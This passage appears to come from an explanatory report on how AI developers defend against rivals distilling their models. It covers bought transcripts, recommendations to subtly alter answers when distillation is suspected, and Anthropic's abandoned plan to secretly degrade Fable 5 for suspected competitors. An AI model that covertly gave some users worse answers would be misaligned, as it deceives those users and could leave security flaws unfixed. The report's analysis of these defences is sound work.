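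Copiers can also buy conversations that other people have had with Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some from vendors whose services had recorded their customers' exchanges. Martindale considers this much harder to stop than direct copying. By the time a company buys the transcripts, the requests are over, and they may have come from thousands of people who didn't know their conversations would be sold. Hiding the model's reasoning makes the transcripts less valuable, but they still contain its answers.

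The American agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic had already tried something similar for a different purpose. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model less effective for users who seemed to be developing a rival frontier model, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Mowshowitz, users objected so strongly that Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours and began visibly sending such requests to Opus 4.8.

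Copiers can learn from a visible fallback which requests were flagged, and Anthropic expected to block more innocent requests as a result. A hidden fallback gives every user reason to wonder whether a poor answer is deliberate. This could be dangerous for defenders, because a subtly worse answer to a security question might leave a flaw unfixed.

### Safety and commercial interest

Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to stop distillation even if no model could write an exploit. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, whether or not those models are safe. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that enforcing this rule through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Mowshowitz thinks the motive may be partly competition and partly safety, and sees nothing wrong with a company protecting its product.

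Training on another model's answers is also common and often legitimate. AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that prominent early research on reasoning was built on Google's Gemini. Lichtenberg (2026) treats Anthropic's February accusations as part of a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using stolen credit cards and false identities is fraud whether or not distillation is acceptable, but it is less clear that a paying customer does wrong by training a model on the answers.

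The finding that ordinary answers can transfer cyber skill makes it especially hard to tell whether a developer is acting for safety or for profit. If the finding is true, either motive alone gives a developer reason to stop rivals copying any of its model's abilities, including how to write a spreadsheet formula. Anthropic has used the campaigns to argue for tighter American controls on chip exports, which would hold back the same rivals.

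A defence can work even if the developer has mixed motives for it, and Z.ai's retreat from Fable is evidence that some defences do. But mixed motives affect how far outsiders should trust a developer's account of what copying can do. Anthropic could help by letting an independent body such as AISI repeat its distillation experiments and publish how much cyber skill a student model gains from ordinary answers alone.
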